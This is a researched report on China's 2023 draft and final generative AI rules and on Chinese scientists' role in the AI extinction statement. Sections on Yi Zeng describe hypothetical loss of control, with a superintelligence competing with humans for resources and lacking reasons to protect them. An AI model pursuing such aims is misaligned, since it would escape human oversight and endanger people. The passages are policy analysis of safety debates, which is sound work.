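# China's draft generative AI rules and the AI safety debate in Beijing, April to June 2023

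## How China regulated algorithms before April 2023

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The public could comment until 10 May, and a less restrictive binding version followed in July. In the same months some Chinese scientists raised a different concern, that people might lose control of advanced AI. Three of them signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction, and a large conference in Beijing included a full day on AI safety.

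By April 2023, the CAC had already issued binding rules on two uses of AI: algorithms that select what people see online, and software that fabricates faces, voices and text. It also ran a registry in which companies describe their algorithms. The CAC reused much of this system in its April draft.

### What the CAC is and what its rules can bind

The CAC is both a state regulator and a Communist Party office. Under its party name, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. It grew out of the party's propaganda system, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The State Council, China's cabinet, created its forerunner in 2011 to clean up the internet, and in 2014 put the reorganised body in charge of online content. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its remit to cybersecurity, data security and personal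 information. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that the CAC's party rank gives it more political clout than an ordinary ministry. He said the central office mostly writes rules and, except in the most important cases, leaves enforcement to local offices of uneven competence.

The CAC's rules on algorithms rank low in China's legal order. Statutes come first, then the State Council's administrative regulations, then "departmental rules", the form the CAC has used for these rules. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule has to implement something of higher rank. Without that basis, a department may not add to the duties of citizens or companies, or to its own powers. This is why the CAC's rules open with a list of the laws they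 implement, and why those laws matter for punishment. The fines in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars. But when the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022, it relied on the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws.

Lawyers had some reason to doubt that the CAC could issue departmental rules. In 2018 the State Council made clear that the CAC was not part of the State Council system, and the personal information law refers to CAC "provisions" rather than "departmental rules". An amendment that took effect on 15 March 2023, less than four weeks before the generative AI draft, probably helps the CAC, because it confirms that other bodies may issue binding rules if a national law gives them the power. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography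 Administration, a party organ that is a state body in little more than name, and the CAC looks like a similar case. Companies had meanwhile been filing paperwork under the CAC's rules since 2022.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reconstructed how the CAC writes a rule, partly from conversations with people who advised on the drafting. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus writes the text. Its technical and legal expertise on AI is limited, so it may consult more than a hundred academics, think-tank researchers and company experts on a single regulation, and some of them draft passages. The text then goes to the other CAC bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC publishes a draft for comment only after these reviews. It then revises the draft, shows it to the ministries again and issues the final version, which some of the ministries may also sign.

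State Council procedures in force since May 2018 set the comment period at 30 days or more "in general", according to The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). They also make party approval part of the process and do not require drafters to tell the public how its comments were handled. Outsiders can therefore compare the published draft with the final text but must guess at most of the bargaining in between.

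### News feeds and face swaps

The first of the two earlier rules concerns recommendation algorithms, which choose and order what each user of an app sees. By 2016 China's most popular news app, Toutiao, used them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* in December 2016 that the app just matched readers with what interested them. He thought it needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach anyone values. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The state press then published more attacks. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

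Sheehan traces the 2021 rules to this quarrel. For decades the party could hold a particular person responsible when an outlet gave a story prominence. With a personalised feed there was no such person, and every reader saw different news.

The CAC published its draft on 27 August 2021, signed the final version with three other agencies on 31 December, and brought it into force on 1 March 2022. Its core provisions address the Toutiao problem. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and set up ways for staff to intervene manually in front pages, trending searches and topic lists. Users also gained the right to switch recommendations off, delete the tags an app has attached to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

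Other clauses had different origins. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described food-delivery riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm, and the article caused a national outcry. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that it prompted a clause on riders' pay and rest. Between the draft and the final text, the CAC also added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, very likely because the competition authority had joined as a signatory. The CAC dropped an explicit ban on discriminatory user tags.

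The second set of rules began with face-swapped video. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the result went viral. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. The CAC's November 2019 rules on online audio and video required labels on fabricated recordings but were vague about what they covered. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images or sound made with AI) as subjects for new laws.

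The name of the eventual rules came from Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, which had its own plans for AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute argued in a report that the term "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term and, with it, a scope far wider than face swaps. Sheehan suspects that the report partly backfired on Tencent, though the regulators may have planned broad rules anyway.

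The deep synthesis rules, released in draft in January 2022, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the service's outputs, and attach an unobtrusive marker to everything the service generates. Where the result could mislead the public, they must add a visible label. If a tool edits people's faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get those people's consent. Some duties extend to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind another provider's service. The CAC and two ministries signed the final text on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

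### The algorithm registry

Both sets of rules rely on a filing system that the CAC created with the first set. Services must file if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which loosely means that they can sway what people think or bring them together to act. The rules do not define these terms further, and companies were at first unsure what they covered. The first filings included search filters and an app that recommends parenting tips.

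A provider must file within ten working days of launching its service. It uses an online form to report its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number. Otherwise, it must refuse and say why. The provider shows the number on its site or app with a link to the published entry. It must report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if it closes the service. A separate clause requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment.

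The public sees only part of what providers file. The first entries appeared in August 2022 and covered 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba and Meituan. Caixin's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) noted that the CAC was asking for only basic information at that stage. The published entries describe in general, non-technical terms what an algorithm does. But Sheehan found a user manual on the registry's website with screenshots of the form, which show that the CAC collects much more. Providers list the datasets they used to train the algorithm, including those they built themselves, and report whether the input data contain biometric or identity information. The CAC keeps this information private to protect trade secrets.

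The CAC may not have been able to do much with such information early on. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its officials understood so little of the technical detail in a meeting with ByteDance that the company's staff resorted to metaphors. Registration still created real work for companies, because they have to register each algorithm rather than each product. Sheehan (2023) reports in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that some had to make more than five filings for a single app.

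The idea for the registry has two possible sources. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tampered with search results for money. Later, while the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rules, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. That directory lists the algorithms city agencies use so that citizens can watch their government, whereas China's registry covers companies and gives more information to the government than to citizens.

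Formally, the registry is a record and not a licence, although regulators began to treat it more like a licence once generative AI arrived. The title of its self-assessment report contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security" and is a recurring problem in translating Chinese AI policy. English translations usually use "security", which often fits the CAC's rules because they deal mostly with harmful information and social order. When a Chinese scientist uses the same word about AI that people can no longer control, "safety" is the better translation. Sometimes a writer means both, and readers can tell only from the context.

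### Why ChatGPT led to new rules

The CAC had regulated one family of applications at a time, while the European Union was working on its AI Act, a single law meant to cover most uses of the technology. Sheehan calls the Chinese approach vertical and the European one horizontal. A vertical rule can be precise about a specific problem, and a regulator that writes several of them gains practice and reusable tools, such as the registry, but each new application may require another rule. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European law, but it progressed so slowly that they had to go ahead without it.

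The drawback showed almost at once, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules and before it published the final text. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to write new text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in material gathered mostly from the internet. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on selected material that adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving. In one fine-tuning method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training then makes the kind they preferred more likely. Developers use such methods for alignment, making an AI system act as its developers or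 users intend.

China's existing rules appear to have already covered chatbots. The translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among the covered technologies, and "smart dialogue" among the services that need a visible label if they could mislead people. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then also an OpenAI board member, considered the rules a solid foundation for regulating chatbots. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions to the April draft, she found it interesting that new provisions had followed so soon.

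The CAC had written the rules with fake video and audio in mind. A label telling viewers that a video is synthetic gives them most of what they need to know, but a label does much less for someone who has asked a chatbot a question and received a fluent, false answer. The rules included little on training data beyond a general instruction to manage it and keep it secure, although a language model's answers depend heavily on that data. They also covered only services offered over the internet, so they did not apply to a model running offline.

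Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in the same collection that China's keyword-based censorship would not work on chatbots. Companies would instead have to build political limits into the models, through their choice of training data and through human feedback. Triolo called this "political alignment", which is narrower than alignment in the general sense.

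The CAC could perhaps have closed these gaps by amending the old regulation, but it usually issues a further rule when the last one proves insufficient. Chinese companies were also hurrying to release rivals to ChatGPT. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and Alibaba unveiled its model, Tongyi Qianwen, on 11 April, the day the CAC published its draft.

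## The draft rules of 11 April 2023 and how they were revised

The draft Measures had 21 articles. They placed most duties on the "provider", meaning anyone who used generative AI to offer services such as chat or image generation. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a widely used English translation.

A company was responsible for the legality of all the data it used in pre-training and fine-tuning. It had to keep out material that infringed intellectual property and normally get people's consent to use their personal information. If it employed people to label data, it had to write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Before launch, it had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithms in the registry.

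Once the service was running, its output had to be "true and accurate" and reflect "Socialist Core Values". The provider had to check users' real identities, protect what they typed, avoid profiling them and guard against addiction. The provider also had to cut off users who broke the law or wrote spam. If the service produced forbidden content, the provider had to filter it and retrain the model within three months. Penalties came mainly from existing laws. Where those laws did not apply, regulators could issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine.

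Comments closed on 10 May. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted the text 13 days later, on 23 May, according to the official order published with its *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). Six other bodies agreed to it: the state planning agency, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The order is dated 10 July. The CAC published the rules on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

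### Scope (Article 2)

In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and to services for the public. On that reading, a university laboratory would have had to comply even if it never released its model. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, Helen Toner called this scope ambitious and unusual. She also noted an apparent contradiction, because the remaining articles dealt only with providers of products and services.

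Sun and Zeng (2023) argue in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that DigiChina's translators misread the sentence that sets out whom the rules cover. The Chinese has two phrases separated by a comma, with no "and": developing or using generative AI products, providing services to the public in mainland China. The translators took these as two separate situations. Sun and Zeng read the second phrase as a condition of the whole article, so the rules cover a developer only if it also serves the public.

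The rest of the draft better fits the reading that development was exempt as long as the model was not publicly deployed. Huang and Curl, working from their own translation, also reached this conclusion in *Decoding China’s Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*. But the wording was loose enough that specialists still disagree. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describe the draft as covering more than public-facing services.

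Neither reading settled who "the public" was. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling asked whether the term covered only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses. Sun and Zeng raised the cases of a model that a company licenses for internal use and an open-source model that anyone can download.

The final Article 2 covers services to the public in mainland China. It expressly exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. In their commentary *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expected this exemption to lighten the burden on model developers and reassure companies that wanted the technology for their own staff. The deep synthesis rules are not limited to public services, so they may still cover a service sold only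 to businesses.

### True and accurate output (Article 4)

The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to take measures against false information. The CAC had reason to worry about false information because in February 2023 a fake article that ChatGPT had written in the style of a government press release spread online, and the police investigated.

A language model cannot guarantee truth, because pre-training teaches it to predict text. Training minimises the average of −log p(next word | preceding words), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed, so it measures only how well the model predicts the text. If the training text often repeats a falsehood, the model scores better by predicting the falsehood. If the text contains almost nothing about a person, the model still completes sentences about them, and tends to use the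 sort of job, date or misdeed that appears in similar sentences. These fluent inventions are called hallucinations. Fine-tuning makes them rarer, but it also works by changing which words are likely, so it cannot guarantee truth either.

Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, made this objection to Article 4 and added that the draft did not define truth. An incomplete answer, for instance, can mislead as badly as a false one. Matt Sheehan thought the requirement made sense for language models but not for images, since nobody can say whether a picture of a dragon is accurate.

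In the final text, providers must take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable, so a false answer alone no longer breaches the accuracy clause. The CAC gave up much less on political content. It kept the reference to socialist values and added a ban on damaging the national image. It did, however, replace a vague clause about upsetting economic or social order with a reference to content that laws and regulations prohibit.

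### Responsibility for content (Article 5)

The draft held providers responsible, as producers, for whatever their product generated. This included companies that offered a model through a programming interface, which lets other companies build the model into their own apps.

Toner found the rule "appealingly simple", since European lawmakers had spent months on the same question, but expected problems in practice. If a travel company built a carelessly designed assistant on someone else's model, the model's developer would be liable for the results despite having no say in the design. In China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023), law professor Kang Tianxiong objected on behalf of providers more generally, arguing that a provider that merely copies and passes on existing content resembles an internet platform and should have the same protection from liability.

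Toner wondered whether the interface clause would survive the consultation, and it did, as part of the definition of a provider. The CAC changed the provider's legal label from "generated content producer" to "producer of online information content". Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the first term was new and undefined, whereas the second comes from CAC rules of 2019. Those rules were meant for people who create, copy or publish material themselves. A chatbot's provider is less directly connected to an answer that a user has prompted, so the extent of its responsibility is still unclear. The final rules also require a service agreement with registered users, but a provider cannot use it to pass all its liability on to them.

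### Security assessment (Article 6)

The draft required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI service opened to the public. Both procedures came from rules for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so the draft in effect treated every generative service as able to do so. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed that the CAC delete the article containing these requirements and assess only services that actually had that ability.

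Huang and Curl read the article as requiring government approval before launch, which could slow adoption of the technology. Paul Triolo doubted that officials with backgrounds in content control had the technical skill to evaluate algorithms. He expected the rules to work mainly as a deterrent at first.

The final Article 17 adopts the substance of the scholars' proposal, but it does not define the two properties, and it is hard to argue that a chatbot that will discuss almost anything with the public lacks them. The change probably benefits narrow tools most, such as a program that only draws furniture.

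### Training data (Article 7)

The draft required providers to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". No one has checked most of the web text that large models learn from, and Toner noted that the copyright status of much of it is unclear. She thought the rule might push Chinese teams to build better filters, but would more likely leave them struggling to assemble datasets as large as their foreign competitors'. Huang and Curl expected cleaning the data to be extremely expensive.

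Consent raised a similar difficulty. Chen Zhi, who directs an innovation institute at a Chinese science policy academy, reported doubts in China Daily about whether regulators could enforce it, since the sources of training data are so hard to trace. Companies that built on open-source models also relied on developers who often do not disclose their training data, and many of those models are modified versions of other modified versions. A company at the end of such a chain could not describe the data or vouch for it.

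In the final text, providers must take "effective measures" to improve the quality of their data. The consent rule is almost unchanged. The draft barred content that infringes intellectual property from the dataset. The final text instead forbids infringing other people's intellectual property rights, which leaves open whether training on copyrighted text is infringement. The CAC also added a requirement that the base model come from a lawful source.

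### Retraining within three months (Article 15)

If a service produced forbidden content, the draft required the provider to filter it and, within three months, to prevent a repetition through further training or similar methods. Huang and Curl thought the CAC wanted to discourage crude fixes like that of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, which refused to answer any question about Xi Jinping.

Luo and Dan listed the deadline among the requirements that could cause practical difficulty, and Sun and Zeng thought users of open-source models might find it impossible to meet. Retraining is also imprecise. It changes the probabilities of many answers at once, and a model that stops making a false claim in reply to one question may make it again when a user words the question differently.

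The final Article 14 has no three-month limit and applies to "illegal content" rather than to everything that fails to meet the rules. Sun and Zeng describe the remaining duty as stopping, removing and reporting such content, but they omit that the article also requires providers to correct the problem through measures such as model training.

### Fines (Article 20)

The draft set its own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the same as in the rules on recommendation algorithms. The fine applied only if no higher law set a penalty, and only if the provider refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. Kang complained that the draft did not discuss the limits of the regulators' powers and hoped the final version would lower companies' costs.

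The CAC removed the fine and the power to terminate a service, but kept the power to suspend one. The fine would have been trivial for a company like Baidu, and regulators can still impose far larger ones under the higher-ranking laws that the CAC used against Didi.

### An invented crime

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a court convicted a schoolteacher of embezzlement. There was no such case, and the teacher complains to the provider.

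Under the draft, the provider is already in breach, because the answer is false and the provider counts as its producer. The complaint triggers Article 13, which explicitly covers reputation and requires a provider that learns of such harm to stop generating the claim and keep the damage from spreading. The provider must also promptly handle any request to correct or delete the teacher's personal information. Caroline Meinhardt, another DigiChina contributor, wondered how companies could promise such changes to their training data. In this case there may be nothing to delete, since the model may have made up the conviction from general patterns. The provider can block answers that combine the teacher's name with crime, and then has three months to stop the model from producing the claim again. If it refuses to correct the problem, it risks suspension or termination, as well as the fine if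 no higher law sets a penalty.

Under the Interim Measures, the false answer alone would no longer put the provider in breach, and a regulator would ask what the provider had done to make its answers accurate. The provider still may not infringe the teacher's reputation. It must handle the complaint promptly, under its published procedure and time limits, and report the outcome. It must also deal with the request for correction or deletion. If the answer counts as illegal content, which the rules do not define, the provider must promptly stop and remove it, correct the model and inform the authorities. The Measures no longer provide for a fine, but the personal information law might apply.

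### Why the CAC softened the rules

The changes closely match the published objections. Sun and Zeng write that several "appear attributable" to feedback from legal experts, from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Duan and colleagues say outright that the CAC drew widely on public comments, though they work for a firm that advises companies on such rules. The complaints were also public, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily printed the warnings about cost two days before the consultation closed.

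But the CAC did not have to explain how it handled the comments, so the evidence that they influenced the revisions is mostly their resemblance to the final text. The ministries may also have prompted changes. Three of the new signatories, the planning agency and the ministries of science and industry, are responsible for promoting AI, and the final text includes new articles on innovation, shared computing resources and public training data. Similarly, a clause on monopolies appeared in the rules on recommendation algorithms when the competition authority became a signatory. The dates do not show which explanation is right, because the CAC may have revised the text in the 13 days after the consultation, started earlier, or accepted further changes from the ministries after 23 May.

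Zou and Zhang see a shift of emphasis from security towards development. They cite the legal scholar Wang Liming, who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. This shows that economic worry was part of the debate, but not that it decided any particular clause. The most likely explanation is that companies and lawyers showed the CAC which clauses were unworkable, and ministries that wanted the industry to grow gave it a reason to listen. This would also explain why the political content rules changed so little, since the published complaints were mostly about cost and feasibility.

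### What became stricter or clearer

Some of the revisions gave regulators more power. Under the draft, providers had to supply descriptions of their training data and algorithms on request. Under the final Article 19, they must cooperate with inspections, explain their data and algorithms, and give "necessary technical, data and other support". Sun and Zeng take this to mean that providers must hand over the actual data and algorithms, which the wording allows but does not explicitly say. Officials must keep what they learn confidential.

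Article 20 of the final text lets the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that reach users in mainland China and break Chinese rules. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but ChatGPT logins were on sale on the shopping site Taobao soon after the chatbot's release.

The rules on content now bind users as well as providers. But the CAC narrowed the duty to prevent addiction so that it covers only minors, and dropped the explicit ban on profiling users.

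### Enforcement up to late 2026

In practice, filing soon worked much like a licence. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an analysis of the filing rules, reports that a major app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps that lacked permission to operate in China on 31 July 2023. By early September, eleven companies had reportedly "received approval". The latest official count is 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps or functions that run on a filed model (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Apps must display their filing or registration number.

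A national standard, in effect since November 2025, sets safety tests for generative AI services. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard requires a test bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. Developers must also reject any data source with more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts.

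The State Council put an AI Law in its legislative plan in June 2023. But China still had no such law in November 2026, when the planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reported that the national legislature's 2026 plan lists the law only as a preparatory project.

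## The Chinese signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, a week after the CAC adopted its rules on generative AI, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted more than 370 signatories, including three Chinese scientists: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

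### One sentence and an earlier letter

The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and proposes no policy. It also doesn't specify the risks or who should deal with them, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at one percent could sign it, as could someone who expects extinction within ten years. The Center for AI Safety kept the text short to make worries about extinction easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

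An open letter two months earlier had asked for much more than the extinction statement, which a company could endorse without changing anything it did. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Labs were to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If they did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign it and complained that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause, but he did sign the extinction statement, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

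Of the three Chinese scientists, only Zeng appears among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed under the pause letter. Others in China signed it for different reasons, according to a *South China Morning Post* article reprinted in Communications Today's *International Circuit*. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's AI institute, thought people had only a couple of years left before AI outgrew them. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology wanted big companies to coordinate their work on language models, but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, wanted to give universities time to rethink homework and exams.

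Zeng told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, why he had signed. He said generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks, while few of the companies building large models talked about prevention. He considered six months necessary but not enough.

In the days after the letter appeared, Zeng's research centres asked 566 people in China about the proposal in an anonymous online questionnaire. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that about 27 percent supported the pause and another 6 percent wanted to stop all research on large models for six months. About 31 percent were opposed, and 30 percent thought a pause would have no effect. But 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large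 model used to serve society, as did 81 percent of those who worked on large models. The sample does not represent the Chinese public, since 85 percent of respondents had already used products based on large models. The results do suggest that Chinese specialists who rejected a pause often still wanted binding rules.

### Who signed in May, and who signed later

Ya-Qin Zhang was the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and had been president of Baidu until 2019. Xianyuan Zhan was an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Zeng ran a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the academy's Institute of Automation and had the clearest formal link to the government. He was one of seven experts on a committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

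The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signatories but did not name them. A copy of the list archived on 31 May already included a fourth signatory from Beijing, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety had added several more signatories working in China. They included Cai Hengjin, who had also signed the pause letter; Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute; Hongwei Qin, a research director at the AI company SenseTime; and Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance. The signatory closest to being a company head was Alvin Wang Graylin, who ran the China business of the Taiwanese electronics firm HTC. The list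 shows no chief executive of a major Chinese AI developer and no mainland official. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed by the first day.

### Yi Zeng's two dangers

Zeng defended the statement on 4 June in the *Global Times*, an English-language newspaper owned by the *People's Daily*. His research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, hosts the full text under the title *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. He began by saying that neither the pause letter nor the statement was meant to hold AI back. He wrote that perhaps only a minority had signed so far, but that the majority would eventually join in once a few people had raised the alarm.

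He compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war because all three are hard to predict, concern everyone and can kill on a huge scale. He described two ways AI might threaten human survival. The distant one involves superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He wrote that many people believe such a system would see humans as ants and compete with them for resources.

The other danger seemed more urgent to him. In his view, current AI only looks intelligent. It processes information without understanding it, so it makes mistakes that people cannot foresee. It does not know what a human is or what death is, so it would not recognise the problem if its actions put human survival at risk, and people might not notice in time. He also worried that AI could inflame hostility and prejudice, and that people could misuse it or build it into lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted developers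 to stress-test their systems for such risks, and proposed a global AI safety committee open to every country.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from an unforeseeable mistake to extinction. An unreliable system such as a chatbot could kill everyone only if somebody first connected it to something capable of mass killing, and Zeng did not describe how that would happen. He did address one such case later. On 18 July 2023 he spoke at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, where, Concordia AI reports, he urged that humans keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

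In the same speech, Zeng warned that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Zeng also repeated his doubt that generative AI was really intelligent, and said that AI should never pretend to be human.

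Zeng could consistently fear superintelligence while doubting that current models understand anything, because the two claims are about different machines. People might trust a present-day system too much, although it cannot tell when it is doing harm. A superintelligent system might understand people very well and still have no reason to spare them, so better understanding would remove only the first danger. Zeng also did not need to think superintelligence was close, because if the solution takes decades, work on it has to start long before the machine exists.

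The two dangers are harder to separate if a system can outperform people without having what Zeng calls understanding. Such a system could have the power he expects from superintelligence and still make the mistakes he expects from current AI because it lacks understanding. His article does not discuss this case. He had not changed his mind about the distant danger by April 2026, when he told a panel convened by US senator Bernie Sanders that there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

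### Robin Li's speech

Four days before the extinction statement came out, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had also raised the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. He was speaking on 26 May at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. As far as Concordia AI knew, he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to mention the subject in public.

Li spent most of the speech on the benefits of large models. On loss of control, he asked the countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules, borrowing Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogan of a "community of common destiny for humankind". He also wanted China to help write those rules, and compared this to a card game in which only those at the table get a say.

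This argument supports both caution and competition. If a country needs strong AI before others will listen to it on safety, then it should build strong AI quickly. Baidu had presented its own chatbot only two months before the speech. Concordia AI read the speech more hopefully, as a possible sign that Baidu would discuss safety with foreign developers. Li's name does not appear on the center's list.

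### What three signatures show

The three Chinese signatories made up less than one percent of the more than 370 people who signed, and two of them worked at the same university. Their signatures are weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general believed, but they could still have mattered if they made extinction risk from AI a respectable subject.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue that prominent Chinese figures who took part in the extinction statement and in Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 helped to legitimise AI safety as a possible policy priority in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

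Chinese leaders later talked about the subject more openly. At the Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2024 the party leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Two years later, according to MIRI, Xi told a Shanghai conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

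But it is hard to say how much of this the signatures caused. Singer and colleagues treat them together with the British summit, which the Chinese government itself attended. They also trace Chinese experts' worries about catastrophic risk back to the late 2010s. In 2021 the committee on which Zeng sits published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control, so the idea had official backing two years before the statement. Zeng's newspaper article is perhaps better evidence, because a party-owned paper printed his defence of the statement within five days, which suggests that its editors considered extinction an acceptable topic.

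The case that safety came second to growth is stronger, and Singer and colleagues make it too. The Interim Measures of July 2023 do not address loss of control, and the CAC had revised them in favour of development. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the leadership pushed for faster adoption of AI. Even the 2024 goal was ambiguous, since the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms rather than loss of control. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but these are voluntary.

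### The signatories' later roles and China's AI safety association

Two of the three scientists went on to represent China regularly in international discussions. Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the first of a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023 and signed a declaration from the series in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zeng sat on that report's expert panel and on a UN advisory body, and he now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues do not mention the third scientist, Zhan.

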